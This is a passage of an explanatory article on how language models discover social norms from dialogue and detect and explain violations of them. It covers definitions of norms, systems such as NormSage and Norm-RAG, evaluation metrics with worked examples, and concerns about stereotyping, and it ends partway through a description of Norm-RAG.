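# How language models discover social norms and detect and explain violations of them

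## What social norms are and what detecting a violation involves

Social norms are shared, mostly unwritten expectations about how members of a group should behave, such as how long to look at a stranger on a train or who takes the last biscuit. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have long studied how norms arise and why people follow them. More recently, computer scientists have asked whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can work out which norms a group holds, notice when somebody breaks one, and explain their judgment. The answer matters for forum moderation and for any chatbot or software agent that interacts with people.

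In an invented example, four colleagues are having lunch. Priya tells the others that her purchase of a flat fell through that morning. "Ours went through in a week," Tom replies. "Under the asking price, too." Nobody speaks for a moment. Then Lena asks Priya whether she would like to share a dessert.

Most readers will see that Tom said something inappropriate, though nobody at the table mentions a rule. To reach the same verdict, a language model has to find the norms that apply. "Do not answer a friend's bad news with your own good luck" applies here. "Leave a tip" is a norm for restaurants, but it has no bearing on what Tom said. The model also has to decide who kept the norm and who broke it. Tom broke it, Lena kept it by turning back to Priya, and the fourth colleague said nothing either way. Finally, the model has to explain the violation by naming the norm, pointing to Tom's words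 and connecting the two. The same words would have been fine if Priya had asked how Tom's purchase was going.

Norm discovery means working out a group's norms from what its members say and do, without anyone stating them. Norm grounding means classifying how a given norm relates to a given conversation: adherence (someone follows the norm), violation (someone breaks it) or irrelevance (the norm does not apply). A model can get one part of this right and another wrong. Suppose Tom is rude in a conversation with Lena. A model might detect the rudeness but wrongly cite a norm against interrupting, or it might identify the right norm but say that Lena broke it.

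### Two definitions of a norm

In *Social Norms*, Chung and Rimal (2016) reviewed research across half a dozen disciplines and complained that scholars use the term "social norm" inconsistently. Two definitions matter most for work on language models.

One account defines norms in terms of expectations. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a norm in a certain kind of situation because they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). They may also believe that others will punish a breach, but the definition does not require this. It does require that their willingness to conform depend on the two expectations. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is therefore a habit and not a norm,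 because people would carry on even if their neighbours stopped.

*An Explication of Social Norms* (Lapinski and Rimal, 2005) treats norms as shared codes of conduct and distinguishes the code that prevails in a group (the collective norm) from what individual members believe that code to be (the perceived norm). The two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Anyone who learned the norm from those guesses would have thought it stricter than it was.

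The other definition, from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, is that social norms are a community's evaluations of conduct as good or bad. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) explains that these are more than private opinions because members expect any representative member to share them. Ordinary people enforce these evaluations by disapproving, refusing to cooperate or trade, or retaliating. A response that penalises a violation in this way is a sanction. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) counts gossip, verbal or physical confrontation, reporting the violator to an authority and avoiding the violator as sanctions.

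The silence after Tom's remark was a mild and not very informative sanction. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that silence, avoidance and exclusion often leave it unclear which rule the offender broke. Tom might conclude that the others dislike talk about money.

Experimenters like the definition of norms as a way of sorting behaviour because they can implement it in an experiment. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that everyone can see. In its simulated communities, a penalty follows each violation, even when the norm is an arbitrary "silly rule" that no model could have known beforehand.

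The definitions give different results for a man who wears hiking boots to dinner. He knows the other guests expect ordinary shoes, but nobody treats him any differently. Chung and Rimal's review calls such customs folkways, which people expect one another to follow but do not find offensive enough to punish when broken. The man broke a norm under Bicchieri's definition but not under the *NormGym* definition, because no sanction backs the expectation.

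A social norm is an expectation, shared in a group, about which behaviour is acceptable in a situation. This definition is safer than one based on sanctions, which are better treated as evidence of the norm, because breaches commonly go unpunished. Rai and colleagues gave 871 people short accounts of everyday misconduct and asked how observers would and should react. People chose "do nothing" 60% of the time when the observer was a stranger, 38% when it was a coworker or acquaintance, and 22% when it was family or a close friend. A model that learned norms only from visible punishment would therefore learn little from watching strangers.

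### What people do, what they should do, and what they write down

"Norm" can also mean what is usual. Researchers call beliefs about what others do descriptive norms, and beliefs about what others think one should do injunctive norms. The two often coincide, but not always. A person may believe that most of the neighbours recycle and still feel little pressure to join in, because nobody would notice. The two can also conflict, as with gossip. The people Rai and colleagues surveyed expected observers of misconduct to gossip about it, but thought that they should not.

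People's behaviour can even hide a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes fieldwork among the Ik, whose starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. They had a reason to hide only because a norm of sharing existed, but someone counting acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that there was no such norm. A language model that equates frequent behaviour with acceptable behaviour will make the same mistake, and training it on more text will not correct it.

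Laws differ from norms in who decides which conduct counts as wrongful. Hadfield and Weingast argue that with a law, an identifiable person or institution decides. This doesn't have to be a state with a police force. Medieval Iceland had a Law Speaker who could settle what the law was, but no central force to impose it. No such office exists to rule on Tom's remark. People work out such norms among themselves, through talk and observation, and have no procedure for repealing them.

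A community rule is a norm that a group has written down but that is not a law, such as a Reddit community's rule against advertising or an office's notice on the fridge. Members may ignore a posted rule and enforce another that nobody wrote down, so a model needs more than the full list of posted rules to detect violations.

Much of the rest is local, holding in one small group and perhaps nowhere else. Li and colleagues give the example of a new care home employee, who has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. General knowledge of good manners would help but would not settle any of these questions.

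### Why a violation is not toxicity, harm or immorality

Software that moderates conversations often looks for toxic language, such as insults, slurs and threats, which is different from looking for norm violations. Tom's remark contains no rude words, so a toxicity filter would very likely pass it.

The man in hiking boots violated a norm, at least if a norm can exist without sanctions, but he insulted nobody, hurt nobody and did nothing immoral. Language can also look toxic without violating a norm, hurting anyone or being immoral. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that members of a minority may reclaim a slur as an expression of identity. This is a legitimate practice among themselves, and a moderator who judges by the word alone will punish people for following their own group's norms.

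Harm can also occur without a violation. A manager who politely turns down a job applicant for good reasons harms that person, but breaks no norm and does nothing immoral. Immorality is harder to separate from norm violation, because most groups have norms against most of what they consider immoral. But suppose everyone in a clothes shop expects the staff to flatter customers, and an assistant falsely tells a man that a coat suits him. He would have bought it anyway and goes home happy. Anyone who thinks that lying is always wrong will call this immoral, although the lie was polite, did not harm the customer and followed the shop's norm.

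The same mismatch is more serious when a norm discriminates against women or minorities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes some do. A person who breaks such a norm may be doing the right thing. To call an act a violation is therefore to say that it goes against a particular group's expectations. Whether the group is right is a separate question, and a system that treats the two questions as one will eventually get one of them wrong.

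### From lists of norms to verdicts on conversations

One way to give a model norms is to write many of them down. *Social Chemistry 101* (2020) did this with crowd workers, who read about 104,000 one-line situations and wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, each stating a norm in one sentence. About 62,000 of the situations came from Reddit, and the rest came from an advice column and a collection of short stories. For "wanting to call cops on my neighbors", one rule was that people should report crimes. The collection became a standard source of training and test material.

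The rules in *Social Chemistry* do not transfer well to conversations. In *NORMSAGE*, Fung and colleagues (2022) took short dialogues, mostly from television series, and retrieved the rule that seemed closest to each. Crowd workers compared these rules with norms that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had written after reading the dialogue. Across 100 dialogues, the workers rated the retrieved rule as best in 6.2% of cases, against 70.4% for the strongest version of the GPT-3 method (more than one norm could count as best). The retrieved rules scored 3.8 out of 5 for relevance, against 4.5 for the GPT-3 norms, so they were usually on topic but not the norm that mattered. Some of the gap may be due to the retrieval method, which relied on an older and much smaller model.

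Better retrieval would still leave two problems. The situations are short summaries with a North American slant, and they may leave out the order of the remarks, which can be what causes offence in a conversation, as it was with Tom. A list made in advance also cannot contain the customs of a care home that its compilers never visited.

Once a model has a candidate norm, it must compare the norm with the conversation. Many researchers use the format of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is unrelated to another. For example, "A man is playing the guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The stage is empty" and is unrelated to "The man is married". In norm grounding, entailment represents adherence to the norm and contradiction represents a violation of it.

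Fung and colleagues give an example of each label:

- In the sitcom *Citizen Khan*, Mr Khan talks over a property manager who is trying to answer him. This contradicts the norm of giving others a chance to speak.
- In *Fresh off the Boat*, a mother tells her unhappy son that they must make the best of their new town, and admits that she is struggling too. This entails the norm of making the best of a situation.
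- In the police series *Castle*, a man under questioning complains that the detective is wasting his time. A norm against lewd comments is irrelevant to this.

The borrowed vocabulary is a little misleading, because Tom's conduct conflicts with the norm, but his remark does not contradict it as one statement contradicts another. A single label also cannot cover a whole conversation in which Tom breaks a norm and Lena keeps it, so Fung and her colleagues also ask the question about one speaker at a time.

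A more direct method is to ask an LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels text, often the output of another model. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) uses a simple one. Its prompt lists the norms and an agent's recent actions, warns against assuming any unstated norms, and asks for a 1 if there is a clear violation and a 0 if there is none. The prompt supplies the norms, so the judge doesn't have to discover them. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) used two judges, one to pick the relevant norms from a list and one to look for violations of them. They left checking the judgements against human experts to future work. Until that is done, a violation rate from an LLM judge reflects how the judge labels behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

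### Measuring how good the verdicts are

Researchers usually test a detector by comparing its verdicts with labels from people. The table shows ten invented remarks. The model gives each remark a score between 0 and 1 and flags a violation when the score is above 0.5.

| Remark | People's label | Model's score | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boasts right after a friend's bad news | violation | 0.95 | violation |
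| Reads a colleague's private message aloud | violation | 0.80 | violation |
| Swears fondly at an old friend | none | 0.70 | violation |
| Says bluntly that the soup is cold | none | 0.60 | violation |
| Asks a new colleague, politely, what she earns | violation | 0.40 | none |
| Turns down a dessert | none | 0.35 | none |
| Changes the subject | none | 0.30 | none |
| Asks for the salt | none | 0.20 | none |
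| Thanks the waiter | none | 0.10 | none |
| Mentions the time | none | 0.05 | none |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. That is no better than the score a program would get by never flagging anything.

Precision is the share of flagged remarks that really are violations. The model flagged four and was right about two, so its precision is 50%. Recall is the share of real violations that the model caught: two of three, or 67%. A cautious detector can buy precision at the cost of recall, and a trigger-happy one can do the reverse, so researchers often combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean:

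F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 0.57. A program that never flags anything gets an F1 of 0. When there are more than two labels, researchers can calculate F1 for each label and average the scores to get macro-F1.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends on the scores but not on the cut-off of 0.5. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless remark. The table has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the model ranks 19 of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.90. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The model evidently ranks remarks better than its accuracy suggests, and with a lower cut-off it would have flagged the question about pay as a violation.

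Kappa corrects agreement for luck. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each side uses each label, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

The model flags 40% of the remarks and people flag 30%, so by chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers also use kappa to compare human annotators with one another. If people barely agree about what counts as a violation, it is hard to call a model wrong for disagreeing with any one of them.

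Accuracy, precision, F1 and kappa also depend on the base rate, the share of all cases that are violations, which is 30% in the table. Suppose the same detector, with the same miss and false-alarm rates, classifies 1,000 remarks of which only 10 are violations. It will catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 283 harmless remarks. Its precision falls from 50% to roughly 2%, while its recall and AUC stay the same.

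## Extracting norms from dialogue with a language model

NormSage, the system behind Mr Khan and the other television examples above, made norm discovery from conversation a research task. Fung and colleagues released it in 2022 and published it at a conference in 2023. It ran on GPT-3, so its scores are a poor guide to what models can do now, but later researchers reused most of its parts and had some of the same problems.

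DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work through one of its programmes. According to *Computational Cultural Understanding Open Evaluation (OpenCCU)*, from the US standards agency NIST, the programme was meant to help people who speak only one language deal with people from another culture. Software for that job needs information about what each side expects.

Private conversations are hard to obtain, so Fung and colleagues used dialogue from *Friends*, *Grey's Anatomy* and other television series, including several about families who live between two cultures, such as *Fresh off the Boat* and *Citizen Khan*. They added a documentary, some negotiations and a collection of Chinese text messages, phone calls and online videos. The Chinese collection supplied about 102,000 of the 140,000 turns of dialogue. Sitcoms can be useful for finding norms even though their characters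 break them for laughs, because a broken norm is often easier to notice than one that everybody keeps.

### From five lines of dialogue to a list of norms

NormSage cuts each transcript into chunks of five lines. GPT-3 receives each chunk with a short description of the material and a question about the norms behind the lines. It returns candidate norms in English, even if the speakers used Chinese. Five lines would be enough to catch Tom's remark at lunch if Priya's bad news came just before it. If she had told the others ten minutes earlier, the chunk would show Tom talking cheerfully about his flat but not why that was tactless.

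The answers to this plain prompt often lacked structure and detail, so Fung and colleagues tried two additions. One was a frame, which sets out the parts a norm statement should have. The other was a cultural indicator, a label for each speaker's background. To get the labels, they gave GPT-3 the Wikipedia summary of a show and asked which culture each person belonged to. For *Outsourced*, in which a Seattle salesman goes to India to train his replacement, GPT-3 labeled Todd Anderson American and Puro Indian. NormSage then added the labels to the discovery prompt, which encouraged statements about particular cultures. One norm from *Fresh off the Boat* was that people in Taiwanese culture more commonly have a heavier lunch.

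The candidates then go through two checks in which GPT-3 judges its own work, a method known as self-verification. In the correctness check, GPT-3 sees the norm without the conversation, answers yes or no to the question "Is this a correct/acceptable social norm?" and gives a reason. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) that could come next. NormSage takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and calculates

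correctness = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

It keeps the norm if the result is at least 0.7. The question conflates whether a group holds a norm with whether the norm is acceptable, though a group may hold an unacceptable norm.

In the grounding check, GPT-3 sees the conversation again and explains whether it entails the norm, contradicts it or is irrelevant to it. This gives a relevance score:

relevance = (P(entail) + P(contradict)) / (P(entail) + P(contradict) + P(irrelevant))

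NormSage discards any norm that scores below 0.6. Entailment and contradiction both count in a norm's favour. This makes sense for discovery because breaking a norm in front of others can reveal it as clearly as following it.

Finally, NormSage compares the surviving norm with those it has already stored. BERT, an older language model, turns each norm into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the cosine similarity between the new vector and a stored one (1 when they point in the same direction) is above 0.95, NormSage drops the new norm as a duplicate. With such a high threshold, two norms with the same meaning but different wording can probably both stay.

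### The scores for Mr Khan

In one scene, Mr Khan talks over Dave, the property manager. NormSage derived from this scene the norm that it is important to listen to others and give them a chance to speak.

To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose GPT-3 gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.15 in the correctness check, with the rest spread over other words. Correctness is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80, which is above 0.7. If it gives "entail" 0.10, "contradict" 0.50 and "irrelevant" 0.30 in the grounding check, relevance is (0.10 + 0.50) / (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.30) = 0.67, which is above 0.6.

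The norm therefore stays. "Contradict" has the highest probability of the three, so the verdict is that somebody broke the norm. In GPT-3's explanation, the violator is Mr Khan, who was not listening to Dave or letting him speak.

A norm against lewd comments would also do well in the correctness check. But if its three grounding probabilities were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70 (again invented), its relevance would be 0.15 / 0.85, or 0.18, and NormSage would discard it.

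A correctness score of 0.80 means that GPT-3 gave "yes" four times the probability of "no", which is useful only if GPT-3's answers match those of the people in the group. Neither this score nor the other one is the probability that a norm is real.

### What people thought of the norms

The main test was the same 100-dialogue comparison in which GPT-3's norms beat the rules from *Social Chemistry*. Ten crowd workers scored the norms for each dialogue from 1 to 5 on relevance, correctness and three other qualities, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows the results as Fung and colleagues added parts to the system.

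| Version | Relevance | Well-formedness | Rated best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with the plain prompt | 3.0 | 2.8 | 25.5% |
| With the two checks | 3.9 | 2.8 | 51.3% |
| With the checks and the added structure | 4.5 | 4.5 | 70.4% |
| A smaller model trained on NormSage's output | 3.8 | 4.2 | 11.9% |

The checks doubled the share of dialogues in which workers chose the norm as best, and the added structure raised it further. Well-formedness improved only with the structure. However, workers' scores conflicted with their choices of the best norm. They scored the plain GPT-3 norms below the rules retrieved from *Social Chemistry* on all five qualities, yet chose the GPT-3 norms as best about four times as often.

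Norms from Chinese and English conversations had the same average score for correctness, 4.6, but those from Chinese conversations scored slightly lower on relevance, at 4.3 against 4.5. The full system took 8.6 seconds per dialogue. Its knowledge base holds more than 20,500 norms, about 1,250 of them specific to a culture.

A separate experiment tested the correctness check on 100 norms, half of which crowd workers had labelled correct and half incorrect. GPT-3 was right for 81% of them and T0pp, a model one-sixteenth of its size, was right for 82%. T0pp also had a clearly better AUC, 92.0% against 85.3%. Fung and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 was inclined to judge the norms correct because it had written them. A different model would be a more independent checker, but T0pp's explanations scored 1.0 out of 5, the lowest possible mark, while GPT-3's scored 4.2.

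### Naming the speaker

The grounding check also works as a violation detector, because it can take any norm and any conversation as input. Fung and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of norm and dialogue, split equally among adherence, violation and irrelevance. GPT-3 chose the right label for 68% of the pairs when the prompt concerned the whole conversation, and for 80% when the prompt named a speaker. Four older models scored between 29% and 33%, no better than guessing among three labels.

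The name helps because one person can break a norm that another keeps, as happened with Tom and Lena at lunch. Cutting the transcript down to one person's lines is a worse solution, because Tom's words are offensive only as a reply to Priya's.

In an easier version of the test, the model only had to classify the norm as relevant or not. Two thirds of the pairs were relevant, so a program that always answered "relevant" would score 67%. GPT-3 scored 79%, only 12 points higher. T0pp scored 67%, but its AUC was higher than GPT-3's (94.2% against 91.6%), so it evidently ranked the pairs well but put the cut-off in the wrong place.

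The published figures for GPT-3 are also inconsistent. In their abstract, Fung and colleagues report an AUC of 94.6% for grounding, but their results table lists 91.6% for the two-way test and 92.7% for the three-way test. No NormSage entry in the table matches 94.6%. The table's figures are safer to use.

All of these tests were small. With 100 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The tests also contained far more violations than ordinary conversation does, and precision drops when violations are rare.

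Raters gave GPT-3's grounding explanations an average of 4.1 out of 5 and preferred them to human-written ones in about 40% of cases. The abstract describes this as matching human quality, which is generous unless many of the remaining cases were ties. The ratings show that the explanations were plausible, but Fung and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not support its verdict.

### Norms without any dialogue

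NormSage derived from *Outsourced* the norm that it is polite in India to offer guests food and drink even if they decline. Five lines of dialogue can show one host doing this, but they cannot establish that it is a custom across India. The dialogue must have prompted GPT-3 to recall the custom from its training, so NormSage was only partly discovering norms.

Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Multi-Cultural Norm Base* that real conversations are unavailable for many cultures and tend to cover a narrow range of situations. Instead of dialogue, they used situational frames, each a combination of ten facts about an imaginary conversation. Five facts describe the conversation (its culture, topic, location, formality and type of norm, such as apology or criticism), and five describe the speakers (their ages, genders, relationship, closeness and relative power).

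Random combinations often make no sense. Pham and colleagues give the example of a student and a professor discussing trivialities in a police station. They removed such frames with a trained classifier and 30 handwritten rules. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) then wrote norms for each remaining frame and checked them with a yes-or-no question, as in NormSage but with a stricter threshold of 0.85. This produced 155,929 norms from 28,804 frames for six cultures: American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian and Afghan.

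People rated 200 norms from each culture. Correctness averaged 3.8 out of 5, with Canadian norms at 4.05, Afghan norms at 4.02 and British norms last at 3.16. This order is strange, since ChatGPT's training data surely contains far more about Britain than about Afghanistan. It may reflect the raters more than the norms. Pham and colleagues report in one place that five native workers scored each norm, and in another that each culture had only one annotator. If the latter is true, a single strict rater could explain the low British score.

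The norms contain useful knowledge. Training on them raised the F1 of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, from 72% to 81% on a separate test of regional etiquette. But Pham and colleagues found that ChatGPT often failed to use all ten facts and wrote norms that were too general. A method that relies on what a model learned in training also cannot find norms missing from the model's training data, such as those of a single care home.

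*NormDial* (2023) also starts from norms and generates conversations. Under human supervision, a language model wrote English and Chinese dialogues in which the speakers follow or break given norms. This is a good way to make test material, but the norms have to come from another source.

### Bringing people into the process

Pujari and Goldwasser (2024), in *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, studied about 23,000 Chinese conversations from television scripts, online forums and chats. They used models such as GPT-3.5 to generate about 110,000 descriptions of the norms at work in each conversation, any violations, and how these affected the people involved.

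Many of the descriptions overlapped. One was about the duty of a husband or wife to care for ageing parents, and another was about filial piety towards parents in old age. A duplicate filter would probably keep both. Pujari and Goldwasser wanted to group them instead, so they had people with knowledge of Chinese culture build what they call norm concepts, in a loop:

1. Software sorts the descriptions into clusters.
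2. A person picks five to ten descriptions that belong together and defines the concept behind them.
3. The software adds similar descriptions to the concept.
4. The person marks good and bad matches, and the software reassigns the descriptions accordingly.
5. The process starts again with whatever is left over.

This yielded 35 concepts, which covered 64% of the norm descriptions. Each concept specifies the settings where it applies, who has to comply, who feels the effects and what a violation looks like. "Respect for authority", for example, covers families, workplaces and organisations. It applies to people in a lower position, such as children and students, and they violate it by deliberately going against those in charge. A concept like this is more useful for detecting violations than a one-sentence norm, because it identifies whose behaviour to examine.

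Three native annotators then checked a sample of 726 descriptions from 239 conversations. The table shows how many were right before any automatic check, after a self-check like NormSage's, and after a check by several agents. The agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different roles. One wrote criteria for a good description, others applied and tested the criteria, and another made the decision.

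| Check | Norm is relevant | Norm concept fits | Verdict on violation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 91.0% | 60.3% |
| Self-check | 82.2% | 93.4% | 64.3% |
| Several agents | 88.4% | 94.8% | 66.1% |

Self-verification raised the share of relevant norms by only 1.2 points but discarded 27% of the relevant ones. The group of agents achieved a larger gain and discarded only about 9%. This fits the suspicion that models are poor at judging their own norms, although the agents also had examples of good and bad descriptions, which may explain some of the difference.

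The last column shows a bigger problem. The models usually found a relevant norm, but even after the best check they were wrong about a third of the time on whether someone had violated it. Guessing would do fairly well on this yes-or-no question. The annotators' agreement on it was 0.68 after correction for chance, so the question was not hopelessly subjective. A system may therefore extract good norms from a conversation and still be bad at judging whether people violated them.

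### Extraction with newer models

More recent experiments use video, film plots or written scenarios instead of transcripts, so their scores are not directly comparable with NormSage's. They still show which of NormSage's problems better models have reduced.

A transcript omits tone of voice, gestures and faces. In *VIDEONORMS*, Varimalla, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro 15-second video clips, with sound, from four American and four Chinese series. For each clip, Gemini had to state a norm, say whom it applied to and whether that person followed it, and cite evidence from both words and body language. Three trained annotators from the relevant culture then corrected every entry. In an earlier pilot, people wrote the norms from scratch, but this was slow and left too much room for disagreement.

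The annotators changed 18–26% of the fields for American series and 42–53% for Chinese ones, depending on the show. Some of these changes may not reflect errors by Gemini, because the Chinese annotators also disagreed more with one another. All three annotators agreed on only 14% of the Chinese items, compared with 54% of the American ones. Varimalla and colleagues nevertheless advise against fully automatic extraction for cultures scarce in the training data.

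Fung and colleagues found almost no gap between Chinese and English. But their raters scored each norm out of five, and a rater can easily give a plausible norm a 4 without noticing the details that an editor would have to correct.

Lenient grading helps generic norms most. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025), people and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote norms for the plots of 80 films from China, India, Iran and the United States. Other people with roots in those countries rated the results. GPT-4o's norms were about as accurate as the human ones, though slightly less so for China, but they were less specific to the culture. A norm such as "it is wrong to betray a friend" (an invented example) would be rated accurate almost anywhere, but a newcomer would learn very little from it. Mentioning the country in the prompt made no significant difference.

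*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested more recent models. Each model read a question with a cultural setting, such as a request for advice on sunscreen in a place with expectations about clothing, and wrote down the norms that applied. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was then given those norms and answered the question. An LLM judge compared the answers with a reference list for 483 questions.

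| Source of the norms | Answers with at least one matching claim | Average share of claims that match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9% | 45.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3% | 49.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues' own generator | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Current models encode many relevant norms that a small model does not mention on its own. But only about half of the claims in the resulting answers matched the reference list. Some of the others may be valid norms that the list lacks.

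The team's own generator is a 9-billion-parameter model trained on short scenes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from norms in 124 countries and regions. In each scene, a person is about to act, follows the norm, or breaks it. The generator has to recover the same norm in all three cases, so it cannot simply assume that whatever people do is what they should do.

The training may not have been necessary. Zhang and colleagues had two people rescore answers to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. An untrained copy of the generator with three examples in its prompt scored slightly higher than the trained one, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

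### Stereotypes and false authority

One entry in NormSage's knowledge base is that in Pakistani culture it is not uncommon for a bride and groom to meet for the first time on their wedding day. The entry comes from *Citizen Khan*, a British sitcom. Critics can object that such knowledge bases turn stereotypes into data, and that a computer's neat statements look more authoritative than they are.

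Fung and colleagues tested whether their norms fitted the cultures named in them. They took pairs of conflicting norms, removed the cultures' names and asked people who knew both cultures to match each norm with its culture. These people were right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 73% for African American and white American norms to 91% for Muslim and Western ones. But this is weak evidence against the objection, because people can easily match a stereotype with its group even if the stereotype is false.

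Fung and colleagues accept that some of the norms may be stereotypical and that automatically extracted norms can seem authoritative. They intend the norms as separate intuitions that help explain people's unstated assumptions, not as a universal code of ethics. They want experts to use the system as a tool and check its output, so every norm comes with an explanation and a source dialogue. They also acknowledge that the system does not distinguish between levels of a culture, such as Cantonese and Chinese.

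Pujari and Goldwasser add that datasets written by people also contain harmful biases. They point out that people from the culture decide which norm concepts to create in their pipeline, and that collecting so much material by hand would have been impractical or hugely expensive.

These answers are reasonable for researchers who read the papers, but they offer less protection once a list is in use. Pham and colleagues also warn that their norms can sound authoritative and need human checks before any practical use, but a model trained on the 155,929 norms, as their Llama 3 was, does not learn that warning.

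Newer models still stereotype countries, though less visibly. In the film experiment, raters found GPT-4o's norms less stereotypical than those written by people. Liu and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to predict how people from each country would rate a norm. For "It is bad to work all of the time", it predicted that a Chinese person would most likely disagree, but the Chinese annotators moderately agreed. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that young bachelors are not encouraged to live alone, while the Iranian annotators were divided. The annotators mostly lived in English-speaking countries, so their views may differ from those of people living in their home countries, but that does not justify assuming that everyone in a country shares the same view.

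In the same study, raters tended to find norms more stereotypical when they also found them more specific to a culture, with a correlation of 0.46. A developer who filters out everything that resembles a stereotype will therefore probably lose some real local norms and be left with more generic ones.

Models are also unreliable at identifying which cultures a norm belongs to. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on norms from 49 countries, asking whether each norm belonged to each of four candidate countries, one at a time. The worst performer, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, linked 33% of the culture-specific norms to at least one wrong country, though some of those answers may be defensible because neighbouring countries share customs. The same model was 97.7% accurate when it only had to say whether a norm was universal, such as the prohibition of torture, or specific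 to a culture. On that simpler question, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled 70% of the universal norms as specific to a culture.

Zhang and colleagues recommend presenting extracted norms as expectations of limited scope, which users can dispute or ignore. The usual format makes this difficult. For example, Pham and colleagues' template, "In [X] culture, it is good to do action [Y], under situation [Z]", includes the culture and the situation but not how many people in that culture would agree.

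## Labelling violations turn by turn in real conversations

Software that helps two people from different cultures talk to each other, as DARPA wanted, has to detect a violation when it happens and identify who committed it. Judging the conversation as a whole comes too late to help them. Several teams have therefore had models label conversations one turn at a time, where a turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks.

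Sahu, Som and colleagues (2025), in *MINDS*, collected 31 two-person conversations for this purpose. In 16, one person spoke only Mandarin and the other only English. In the other 15, the languages were Spanish and English. The team recruited 12 Mandarin and 22 Spanish speakers and never paired the same two people twice. The conversations contain 835 turns, about 27 each.

The conversations are real in that two people talked without lines written by a model or a television writer, but Sahu and colleagues list "simulated or partially controlled" dialogue among the study's limitations. In one turn, a speaker demands the dismissal of the junior surgeon who performed an operation, which sounds more like role-play than spontaneous conversation.

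### What the annotators labelled

Annotators gave each turn one or more norm categories and marked each category as adherence or violation. The 13 categories are things people do by speaking, such as greeting, thanking, apologising, criticising, or making, granting or refusing a request. The label "Criticism, violation" therefore means that somebody criticised in an unacceptable way. It doesn't identify the norm, which might be one against criticising an elder or one against criticising people in public. No category covers responses to bad news, so Tom's remark at lunch would fit none of them.

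A single turn can follow one norm and violate another. The annotators judged the demand about the surgeon acceptable as a request but unacceptable as a criticism.

| Conversations | Labels | Violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin and English | 1,177 | 63 | 5.4% |
| Spanish and English | 643 | 153 | 23.8% |
| Both | 1,820 | 216 | 11.9% |

These are counts of labels, and many turns have several. At most 216 of the 835 turns contain a violation, and the true number is probably lower. In both sets, violations occur mostly in criticism and disagreement.

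The large difference between the two sets is hard to explain. The Spanish conversations may have been more heated, since they contain relatively more criticism and disagreement, while the Mandarin ones contain more persuasion. But five annotators labelled the Mandarin set and six labelled the Spanish set, so one group may have been stricter.

Figures on annotator agreement would help to settle this, but Sahu and colleagues do not publish any. They calculated kappa for turns with more than one annotator, but report only that agreement was high in several sessions. Some turns had only one annotator, so nobody checked those labels.

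In bilingual conversations, it can also be unclear whose norms apply. An English speaker may disagree in a way that is polite in Chicago but rude in Beijing. That turn would adhere to one group's norm and violate the other's, and a single label cannot record both.

### How Norm-RAG reaches a verdict

Sahu and colleagues also built a system called Norm-RAG to label the turns automatically. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant text and adds it to a language model's prompt. Norm-RAG looks up passages in a document that defines norms and gives examples. The model chooses from a fixed list of categories, so the part of the task that the researchers call norm discovery is closer to norm grounding.

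The system works as follows:

1. It cuts the norm document into chunks. It turns each sentence into a vector and compares it with the sentence before. If their cosine similarity reaches a threshold, the sentence joins the current chunk, and otherwise it starts a new one. An unusual example can split one norm in two, so the system then merges neighbouring chunks whose average vectors are similar enough.
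2. A language model, such as GPT-4o-mini, describes each chunk by four attributes: the speaker's intent, the relationship between the speakers, the wording, and the conditions that trigger or limit the norm.
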